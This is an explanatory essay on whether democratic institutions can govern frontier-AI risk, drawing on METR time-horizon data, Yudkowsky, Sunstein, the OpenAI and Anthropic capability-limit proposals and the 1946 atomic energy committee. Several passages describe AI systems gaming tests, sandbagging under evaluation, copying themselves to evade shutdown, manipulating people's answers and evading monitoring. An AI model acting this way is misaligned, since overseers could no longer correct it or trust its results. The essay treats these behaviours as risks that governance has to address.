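# Whether democratic institutions can govern the risks of advanced AI

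## What governing AI risk by democratic means would involve

Democratic governance of AI risk is the attempt to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI systems through institutions that answer to the public. These are elected legislatures and executives, the agencies and courts that work under law, and organised public deliberation such as citizens' panels. The task is difficult partly because nobody can yet guarantee how an advanced AI system will behave, and partly because elected generalists have to decide about things that only specialists understand, a problem that long predates AI.

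"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, those that can write, program, analyse data and operate a computer. Examples in late 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the two companies are frontier developers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a survey for the China-based World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold of size or computing power. That is enough for a survey, but the drafters of a statute have to decide which firms it binds.

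Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. It arises because developers train models on measurable stand-ins for what they want. A coding model that is rewarded whenever its programs pass a set of tests may learn to alter the tests. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot easily stop or correct. An AI agent with access to a firm's servers might copy itself to outside machines and keep running after the firm shuts down the original.

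Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define loss of control more strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that existing systems could not yet cause this but were improving in relevant abilities such as autonomous work.

Other severe risks do not depend on an AI system disobeying people. A novice might follow a model's instructions to make a pathogen, and several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help someone do this. Criminals might use a model to break into a hospital's computers. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, according to Bengio and colleagues. Services in health care, finance and education also now rely on a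 handful of models, so a single flaw could disrupt clinics and banks on the same day.

Democracies divide the work of governing AI risk among several institutions. A legislature sets the aims in law and approves the funding. An agency applies the law, and the legislature usually delegates the technical details to it. Courts review whether the agency has stayed within its powers. Voters can replace the politicians who set the aims, but they can punish a failure only if they learn of it.

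### Legitimacy, technical adequacy and capacity

People arguing about AI policy often merge three questions. The first is whether a decision is legitimate, meaning that the people who must live with it had a proper say, directly or through those they elected. The second is whether the measure would work technically if everyone carried it out as written. The third is whether the body in charge has the staff, money, expertise, access to information and legal powers for its task.

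Suppose a parliament holds open hearings and then votes by a large majority to require an off switch in every frontier model. The decision is legitimate, but the law fails if a model can copy itself beyond the switch's reach, however large the majority. Even if the switch works, the law may achieve very little if the ministry has only four inspectors and no right to enter a data centre. A company could also install a working switch without being required to. The public would then be safer, but it would have had no part in the decision, and the next chief executive could reverse it.

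A government can hire engineers, and a legislature can grant an agency the right to inspect, but neither step supplies a scientific method that does not yet exist. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours, whereas mature safety-critical industries often must meet numerical reliability thresholds. A company board or a council of experts faces this problem just as much as a parliament does, so it is by itself a poor argument for guardianship, the political scientist Robert Dahl's word for rule by a qualified minority on the ground that ordinary citizens lack the competence.

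### Five questions for any proposal

Five questions help distinguish a proposal that addresses a technical problem from one that only names a good process. They serve here as a common test for very different cases, and do not come from any statute or published framework.

1. Which failure is the measure supposed to prevent?
2. What evidence would show that failure, or its approach?
3. What triggers action?
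4. Who can act, and with what means?
5. Who holds them to account?

Hardly anyone would vote against a law that said only "developers must keep powerful AI under human control", but the wording leaves unclear which failure its drafters want to prevent. "Control" could mean that a person approves every consequential action, or only that operators can halt the system when they choose, and the two require different engineering. The law also wouldn't address deliberate misuse, because a terrorist who plans an attack with a model's help has the model under human control throughout.

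If the drafters mean the ability to halt, the obvious source of evidence is model evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before or after release. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In experiments, some models have also performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a pass in a crash test is for a car. Incident reporting, which requires developers to tell a public authority when a system causes or nearly causes serious harm, supplies evidence from real use, but only after the harm or near miss.

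The word "powerful" is too imprecise to determine when a law's duties apply. Drafters could replace it with an amount of training computation, as the European Union's AI Act does for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. That amount is fairly easy to check, but developers now also improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold does not account for. A capability threshold would track the danger more closely, but someone would have to test the model and announce the result, quite possibly over the developer's objections.

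Baird (2026) points out in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that the United States placed its AI testing body inside a standards institute, which builds consensus and does not regulate. An agency that could enforce the law would need staff able to judge a developer's tests, the authority to order a halt, and access to unreleased models, since leading companies have more capable systems in-house than they offer the public.

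Accountability is the hardest requirement to meet, because overseers can fail too. A regulator may come to serve the industry it oversees, which political scientists call capture, and outsiders can detect this only if they see some of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates this problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to the company. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose where redactions mattered. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, whereas a legislative committee with the power to demand documents and meet in private could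 examine the evidence itself.

A fuller version of the law might apply once a model passes a stated level in tests by a named agency. The developer would then have to demonstrate that it can halt every running copy within an hour, and report any failure within three days. The agency could suspend the model, the developer could appeal to a court, and the agency would report to the legislature each year. These details are invented, and engineers might think the one-hour limit absurd, but they could debate it, whereas "human control" is too vague to debate. The law would still depend on the tests measuring what their designers intend.

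### The mismatch of pace

Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. METR's "time horizon" can be used to roughly calculate the gap. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks and times them, then runs AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent can run unattended, and agents usually finish much faster than people.

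*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure and put the best models of March 2025 at about 50 minutes. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 to about 131 days. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

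A single US Congress lasts two years. If a doubling time of *d* months held throughout, horizons would grow over that period by a factor of 2 to the power 24/*d*:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2019 | 7 months | 3.4 | about 11-fold |
| Trend since 2023, as of January 2026 | 131 days | 5.6 | about 48-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 6.7 | about 100-fold |

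The last row is an extrapolation, so small errors in the doubling time compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons of individual models were much less certain. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by up to 10% in either direction, two-year growth could be anywhere from 67-fold to 170-fold.

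The hundredfold growth in time horizons was measured on METR's tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check whether they were completed successfully. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) also calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

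AI performance lags on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that time horizons extrapolated from METR's measure at 80% success are 33 times those OpenAI reports from its own internal work and 41 times those Google reports from its own.

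These are good reasons not to read METR's chart as a forecast of when all office work will be automated. They are less reassuring about severe risks, because cybersecurity is one of the fields METR tests, and an attacker who can easily try again can tolerate failing half the time.

Even so, a legislature need not rewrite its law at every doubling. A duty to report serious incidents makes as much sense for a model with a hundred-hour horizon as for one with a one-hour horizon. Technical details, such as a computing threshold or a list of approved tests, do go out of date, but a legislature can delegate them to a body able to revise them quickly. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes "if-then" triggers fixed in advance, so that independent review, tighter access or suspension follows automatically if certain abilities or patterns of incidents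 appear. Public bodies would monitor capabilities continuously and review their arrangements every quarter or half-year. Xavier does not test the scheme empirically, but its logic seems sound to the extent that somebody can tell when a trigger's conditions have been met.

That condition is hard to meet. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and it did not publish results on longer tasks until November. In the meantime, a regulator with a trigger set at 20 hours could not have relied on METR's measurements. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks for a single evaluation, and it does not promise to cover every notable release. If a legislature delegates the job of keeping pace with AI to an agency, the agency needs enough evaluators to do it.

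### Evidence and staff

Many public bodies have too little evidence and too few evaluators. Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Evidence is lacking partly because the science is incomplete, but companies also withhold much of what they know, including what data they trained on and how models performed in internal tests. Outsiders cannot simply repeat the work, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

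Bengio and colleagues write, in general terms, that some institutions struggle to build a staff with enough technical capacity to engage with AI research, and that others may not yet appreciate the scale of what is happening. They also note that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, disclosure rules, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Most of these measures are too recent for anyone to know how useful they are.

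Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries in more detail, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most countries scored relatively well on institutions and organisation, but worse on technical evaluation, verifying that developers comply, and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The survey does not rank countries, and it would miss any capacity that governments keep secret. Still, a missing reporting channel is an especially serious gap for a democracy, because agencies, courts and voters can respond only to failures they learn about.

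## The 2007 call for democratic AI development and later proposals like it

People were calling for democratic control of AI long before frontier models existed. At the 2007 Singularity Summit, a conference on machines that might one day surpass human intelligence, one speaker wanted AI development to be democratic and multinational. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, asked what that would involve.

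In *Applause Lights*, Yudkowsky (2007) recounts describing two arrangements to the speaker. In the first, a group of democratic republics forms a consortium to develop AI, and some interest groups get far more influence than others, as happens in ordinary politics. In the second, a few rebel programmers build an AI in a basement and instruct it to poll everyone in the world, handing out phones where necessary, and do whatever the majority says. He asked which was more democratic, and whether the speaker would feel safe with either.

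The speaker thought the consortium sounded like a magazine editorial and the basement like a film plot. He had in mind something like the Human Genome Project, an internationally sponsored research effort. Yudkowsky asked how interest groups would resolve their conflicts in a structure like that, and the speaker said he didn't know.

Yudkowsky concluded that the call had no content because it didn't specify a mechanism for settling disagreements. He argued that nobody would need democracy if everyone wanted the same thing, so a call for it has to include such a mechanism, whether a direct vote, an elected legislature, or even an AI that responds to voters. He quoted a dictator whom readers later identified as Roberto Viola, Argentina's military president in 1981. Viola told an interviewer that his country was already within a democratic system, although some factors were missing, "like the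 expression of the people's will".

The anecdote is a little unfair to the speaker, the futurist Jamais Cascio, who complained in the comments under *Applause Lights* that Yudkowsky had left out important parts of his replies. Cascio had called both arrangements caricatures, said that the messy consortium would have some critical benefits, and described democratic development as an important unsolved problem. Yudkowsky conceded that the recording differed from his memory, since Cascio had brought up the Human Genome Project unprompted.

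The text of Cascio's talk, on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), is also more specific than the anecdote suggests. Cascio worried that a few hundred technologists would build their own unnoticed biases into AI. His preferred remedy was to open the software to millions of collaborators, who could look for flaws and reshape it to reflect more people's interests. He accepted that this would bring accidents and some deliberate harm, and suspected that nobody yet knew how to "democratize the singularity". Open source lets outsiders find problems but doesn't settle what to do when they disagree about the remedy, so it leaves Yudkowsky's question unanswered.

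### Reversing a statement

Yudkowsky calls a statement an "applause light" if it works like the sign used to cue a studio audience to clap. To detect the more blatant ones quickly, he suggests reversing the statement and seeing whether anyone would assert the result. For example, "We need to balance the risks and opportunities of AI" becomes "We shouldn't balance the risks and opportunities of AI", which sounds absurd, so the original probably conveys nothing new. He accepts that such a sentence can introduce a topic or emphasise a specific proposal, but objects when no specifics follow.

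The call for democratic AI passes this test, because some people do assert the opposite. Cascio expected a semi-hostile response at the summit because he had argued against the audience's image of itself as heroic rebel programmers. The claim that AI development should be democratic was disputed there, but it left out everything a legislator would need to draft a law.

The test can also mislead in the other direction. One reader pointed out that radical pacifists have won praise for refusing to balance the risks and opportunities of war, so even the sentence about balance has opponents. Another compared the spoof speech at the end of Yudkowsky's post, which consists entirely of applause lights, with an open letter that leading AI researchers signed about seven years later. The letter was similarly bland, but the reader considered it a milestone for AI safety. That seems plausible, because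 a bland sentence can carry information when its signers had previously kept quiet.

### Choosing an aim and building a system that pursues it

Yudkowsky's post is about conflicts between people. Adding the problem of alignment produces a stronger argument:

1. A democratic procedure turns people's conflicting preferences into a decision, such as an aim for an AI system.
2. Someone then has to build a system that pursues this aim. How the system behaves depends on how its developers trained it, whatever the voters intended.
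3. Nobody has a method that guarantees a match between the behaviour and the aim.
4. Two projects could therefore hold the same vote and adopt the same aim, and one could end up with a safe system and the other with a dangerous one.
5. So the word "democratic" does not tell anyone whether a project has dealt with alignment.

The basement scenario illustrates the second and third steps. Yudkowsky's rebels instruct their AI to follow the majority, and the story assumes that it will. But if they had trained it to maximise the number of people who report being satisfied with its decisions, it might have learned to pressure the people it polled or to alter their answers.

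The labels "private", "expert-led" and "multinational" are no more informative about alignment than "democratic" is. This argument leaves open the possibility that democratic procedures affect safety. A legislature can pay for alignment research or forbid a release until the developer has passed certain tests. But those effects come from specific powers, which a general call for democracy doesn't mention.

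A proposal also has to work with the cooperation it can realistically get. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) sorts strategies for reducing risk by how many people must take part. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of an existing body, such as one country's legislature or the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place for a particular task. Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable and majoritarian ones occasionally workable over decades. He considered local ones the most plausible in general, because raising a hundred million dollars is much easier than changing world politics.

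He argued that a majoritarian strategy for AI makes sense only if the first powerful AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself and a majority of safe systems can protect people from a few unsafe ones. Legislators could then require researchers to report their safety methods, or penalise those whose systems did damage. Some developers would still make mistakes, but the world could absorb them. If one system could cause a catastrophe alone, a law that most developers obeyed would not be enough.

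Under any democratic proposal, a national vote binds only developers within that nation's reach. Leading models are so expensive to build that there are few frontier developers, and a few legislatures could regulate most of them. Those legislatures would still need a way to deal with developers in countries that haven't agreed to the rules.

### When vague wording is useful

Legislators often choose vague words deliberately. In his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that legislators have often been able to create large regulatory agencies only by settling for general requirements. They could agree that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable", or should provide "a margin of safety", and they left the details to people who had taken no part in the bargain. If they had insisted on exact numbers, they might not have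 created an agency.

This is a good defence of a vague statute but a weaker one of a vague speech. A statute that uses the word "reasonable" also names the agency that has to interpret it, and people who object to the interpretation can usually go to court, whereas Cascio's call named nobody to interpret it. The AI bills before the US Congress in 2026 can delegate the details, provided that they specify who will fill them in and with what powers.

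Even proper delegation depends on the agency having a way to apply its instructions. An official can turn "a margin of safety" into a number for a bridge, but not yet for a frontier model, so an AI agency given that instruction might fall back on whatever tests existed.

Sunstein is more interested in agreement on concrete rules among people whose reasons differ. Some people want to protect endangered species because they feel an obligation to nature. Others care about ecological stability or hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine, and they can all support the same law. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, meaning that people agree on an outcome and a modest explanation for it without agreeing on a deeper theory. Drivers can also accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour without sharing a philosophy of punishment.

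AI policy offers many opportunities of this kind. One legislator may fear loss of control, another may fear cyberattacks on hospitals, and a third may distrust large companies. All three could vote to make developers report serious incidents within three days without agreeing on how likely an AI catastrophe is, a question experts haven't settled either.

The agreement might break down over the details. The legislator who distrusts companies would want the reports published, while the one worried about cyberattacks might want them kept secret until somebody had fixed the flaw. Agreement also doesn't show that a rule works, because people can support the same useless test for different reasons.

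In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) advises people who disagree about an abstraction to move to something more particular, which is what Yudkowsky was asking Cascio to do. Sunstein's work therefore can't be used to defend every vague call for democracy. But in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) considers agreement on abstractions crucial to writing constitutions, where people endorse "freedom of speech" long before they agree on what it covers. Cascio's talk might count as a similar early step. Vague calls are harder to excuse on those grounds nineteen years later, with some laws in force and others under debate.

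### Permission to build

Perhaps Yudkowsky asks the wrong thing of the public. People who know nothing about reactor design can still refuse to have a nuclear plant in their district, or insist on a lower accident risk than its builders would accept. On this view, voters decide whether a project goes ahead and how much risk they will bear, and engineers have to meet those conditions.

Lazar and Pascal's *AGI and Democracy* (2024) makes the best-known case for requiring public permission to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alex Pascal worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. They define AGI as a non-biological system that performs any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. They argue that the debate has covered only guardrails, the rules that shape how companies build AI, and not whether the public wants AGI at all.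 A few people at a few companies are making that choice. No board of directors can represent everyone it will affect, and if the public says nothing, the companies will treat silence as consent.

Lazar and Pascal also distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that consults the public on how its models should behave still decides which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. Where the public interest conflicts with the return on tens of billions of dollars, they expect the investors to prevail, whatever the company's legal structure. They want democratic oversight of private developers and a "public option", a publicly funded counterpart to private research.

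Their argument is a strong reply to the claim that voters lack the expertise to decide. Whether a benefit is worth its risk is a question about values, on which computer scientists have no special authority. An earlier version of the essay in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal 2024) also cites human cloning as proof that societies can stop a technology if they choose.

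One remaining difficulty is that permission to run a risk normally depends on an estimate of that risk. A voter might accept a one-in-a-million annual chance of disaster and reject one in a hundred, but for frontier AI nobody can say with confidence which is nearer the truth. The public could withhold permission until somebody can. That position is coherent, and it means the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. The other difficulty is that governments and companies expect far greater profits and military advantages from AI than human cloning ever offered its backers, so they would have a much stronger incentive to break a ban on AGI than a ban on cloning.

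Lazar and Pascal do not think solving alignment would be enough to make AGI safe for democracy either. They argue that if AGI became better than people at governing, institutions would be tempted to let it enforce rules, then write them, and eventually set society's priorities. People could lose control this way without any dramatic incident. They add that automating a task and relying on people to step in at critical moments has failed in every field that has tried it. In their view, AGI would be safe for democracy only if institutions run by people were both able and expected to control it.

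It is unclear how well existing institutions could do this. In *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, Lazar describes liberal democratic institutions as "sliding into a basin of mutually reinforcing crises", and allows that AI may be the best hope of getting them out. If a public can't get its decisions carried out on ordinary matters, it will struggle to enforce a refusal against the world's richest companies.

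### Proposals in 2023 and 2025

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever discussed how to prevent an existential catastrophe from systems far more capable than AGI. They suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. They also expected that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

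This proposal answers most of the five questions fairly well. Audits, safety tests and records of computing power and energy use would supply the evidence. The agency could inspect systems and restrict their deployment. Its powers would apply to any project above a threshold of capability or resources, and smaller projects would not need licences or audits. Companies could start voluntarily, and individual countries could act before an international body existed.

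The growth limit was the weakest part, because the three men did not say how to measure capability. METR's time horizon did not exist yet, and measuring the best models with it has since proved difficult. Different measures of progress can give very different rates of growth, so whoever chose the measure would largely determine how strict the limit was.

On accountability, the three men wanted the world's public to set the limits and default behaviour of AI systems democratically, but admitted, "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism". Cascio had given the same answer sixteen years earlier, though the three men also promised to experiment. OpenAI was proposing what Lazar and Pascal call an input, since the public could help choose the limits but could not refuse the whole project. The three men thought that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky, and that success would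 require something like a global surveillance regime.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organised the statement. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to Barack Obama. They are very unlikely to have shared a political philosophy, so the statement is a fair example of people agreeing on a rule for different reasons.

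It also avoids the error that Yudkowsky's question exposes. Scientists have to judge whether the technology is safe and the public has to judge whether it wants it, and neither scientific consensus nor public support is enough without the other. The reversal test also gives a clear result, since OpenAI had argued for continuing to build.

The statement does less well on the five questions. Its concerns range from economic obsolescence to human extinction, and no single measure could address them all. A scientific consensus would be evidence of safety, but the signatories did not say whose views would count or how many scientists could dissent. "Strong public buy-in" could mean a referendum in every country or one favorable opinion poll in the United States. Because the ban would apply by default, its supporters do not need to define a warning sign that would trigger it. They would still need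 to define superintelligence precisely enough for a developer to know when to stop. The statement names no body to enforce the ban or decide when to lift it, so voters would have nobody to hold to account.

These gaps are forgivable in a short public statement, and a more detailed one would probably have drawn fewer signatures. A government that wanted to act on the statement would have to fill nearly all of the gaps.

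### The capability limits proposed in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman returned to the subject in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The title fails the reversal test, since hardly anyone argues openly that people should lose control. Their proposal is more contentious. They want frontier developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to raise those limits only as safeguards improve. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they argued even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

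OpenAI's chief scientist had already suggested a yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a model to predict a huge body of text, and that developers should track how well it does this. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or fragment of one. If it gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −log *p*. Averaging over *N* tokens gives

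loss = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models were starting to solve open problems in mathematics by the time it had fallen to about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 and the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. These changes look small compared with the difference in what the models could do.

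Under Pachocki's plan, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. This is an advance on a call for control because engineers can compute the loss and argue about the number. It may also improve on thresholds of training computation, which do not account for gains in efficiency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR commentator who considered perplexity much better than computing power for this reason but doubted that it was exactly the right measure for setting a pace. Mowshowitz called it a good candidate for one of several measures.

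Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

His main objection is that loss misses what happens after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, developers reward a model for outputs that score well, for example when it solves a problem correctly. This can greatly improve the model without changing its pretraining loss. The Japanese site oaoage summarises Kaplan's figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), which compares loss with Anthropic's internal index of capability:

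| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to let loss fall below 0.90, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable by Anthropic's index. Anthropic's own models show the same effect on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140.

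The second drawback is that developers can shift the number by reorganising training or reformatting the test. The third is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. That seems right to the extent that reinforcement learning rewards teach models to game their scoring, like the coding model that alters its tests.

Pachocki proposed using loss alongside other measurements. Kaplan, as oaoage reports, suggests combining measures of overall capability, of the ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Their positions are therefore closer than their exchange might suggest. But evasion of monitoring is much harder to measure than loss, especially in a model that behaves differently when tested.

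Altman and Brockman want to prevent loss of control, in a sense broad enough to include obedient systems that nobody understands. Development would halt when a model's loss or another measurement reached a limit. It isn't clear how a limit on loss would become a limit relative to people, since perplexity does not compare a model with a person. The developers themselves would each adopt the limits, measure their own progress, and apparently judge whether their monitoring had reached the milestone.

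The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier or government overseer in either of the OpenAI essays. Kaplan mentioned outside checks, including evaluators embedded in the companies, but METR's experience at Anthropic showed that the company may keep the right to redact what such evaluators publish. In 2023, Altman and Brockman wanted an international authority with the power to inspect and restrict, but they had no measure for it to use. In 2026 they have a candidate measure, but there is still no such authority to use it.

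Some evidence supports the plan. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". A frontier developer can evidently stop for a while without a law requiring it. But the public had no say in when OpenAI stopped or resumed, and a rival that did not pause would have gained an advantage. Voluntary limits are close to what Yudkowsky calls a unanimous strategy, because each company's willingness to hold back depends on the others doing the same.

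A public body could fix some of this. Kaplan points out that nobody can compare the companies' loss scores directly, because each company now measures loss on its own private code. A common limit of 0.70 would therefore mean something different at each firm. An agency could keep a secret collection of text and code and run every developer's pretrained model on it before further training. It would need legal access to unreleased models, staff who could spot manipulation, and very good computer security. It would also need separate tests for whatever reinforcement learning adds. A legislature could then decide who sets the limits and who may approve crossing them, which Altman and Brockman left to the companies.

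## Congress and nuclear weapons after 1946

Congress has once before taken charge of a technology that was dangerous, secret and too technical for most of its members to understand. In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, it gave control of atomic energy to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of its own members, to oversee the agency. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who published a study of the committee in 1961, thought it was probably the most powerful in the history of Congress. By the time the committee was abolished in 1977, critics were accusing it of promoting nuclear power.

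The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) recounts the history of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the 9/11 Commission had suggested as a model for overseeing intelligence. During the Second World War, four committee chairmen quietly approved money for the bomb, and the government hid the funding in the budgets of several agencies. In 1945 the War Department drafted a bill that would have kept atomic energy largely in military hands. President Truman backed it at first, then privately withdrew his support, partly because it limited his power to dismiss the people in charge. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator, held months of hearings and produced an alternative bill for civilian control, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946.

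Members barely discussed the Joint Committee in the floor debates and worried more about the Atomic Energy Commission. Representative Clare Boothe Luce said that many colleagues disliked giving five commissioners such sweeping powers, but feared for national security if they refused. This unease may explain why Congress accepted such a strong committee to oversee the commission.

### The committee's powers and staff

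The Joint Committee had eighteen members, nine from each house, and no more than five from each house could belong to the same party. House and Senate leaders usually chose senior members, including some from the armed services and foreign relations committees. Members could join without giving up another committee seat, and few left, so they had years to learn the subject.

| Power | How it worked |
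|---|---|
| Information | The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". From 1954 the Defense Department had the same duty on atomic matters, and all other agencies had to answer the committee's requests about their atomic work. |
| Legislation | Every bill mainly about atomic energy went to the committee, which sent identical reports to both houses. If the houses disagreed, members of the committee negotiated the compromise. |
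| Money | From 1954 the AEC needed an authorising law for new construction, and from 1963 for everything it did. The committee wrote these laws. |
| Delay | From 1951 the AEC had to lay certain decisions before the committee before acting on them. The 30-day wait for sharing secret data with other countries was the earliest such rule. |
| Appointments | The committee's senators held hearings on the president's nominees to the AEC. |

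The committee insisted on hearing about decisions while they were still pending. Green and Rosenthal found that the committee shaped policy mainly by taking part in the executive's deliberations and much less by passing laws.

The Joint Committee could also hire the experts it needed and set their pay. Its staff averaged about 20, at a time when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks, and it could borrow people from the AEC. A panel of senior members from both parties and both houses had to approve each professional appointment. Members of Congress have access to secrets through their office, but their staff need security clearances. Without cleared staff, a member may have nobody to explain a secret document. The Joint Committee saw restricted data that other committees could not, and from 1954 it could classify its own papers.

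Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were. He found out after joining the Joint Committee in 1971, but more than 500 other elected members still lacked that access.

The committee's power depended on its members as well as the statute. It was fairly passive until late 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, when it began pressing a cautious AEC to expand. Its right to information had force because senators were willing to fight an administration over it. In the mid-1950s the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, withheld information that he considered part of his confidential advice to President Eisenhower. Senator Clinton Anderson led the opposition, and in 1958 Strauss declined another term. The committee agreed to confirm his successor, John McCone, only after McCone assured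 members that he shared their view of how to run the AEC.

### What it achieved and why Congress abolished it

A contemporary observer reported that the committee got the credit for the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, for saving the nuclear submarine *Nautilus* from hostile admirals, and for nearly all of the country's civilian nuclear programme. Green and Rosenthal thought that under ordinary committees the United States would have invested much less in atomic energy and developed less advanced technology.

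These were successes in promoting a technology, though whether the hydrogen bomb counts as one depends on one's view of deterrence. The members had believed in nuclear power from the beginning, so the industry hardly needed to capture them. Their shared purpose helped them act together, but it probably also gave them little reason to look for problems with reactors.

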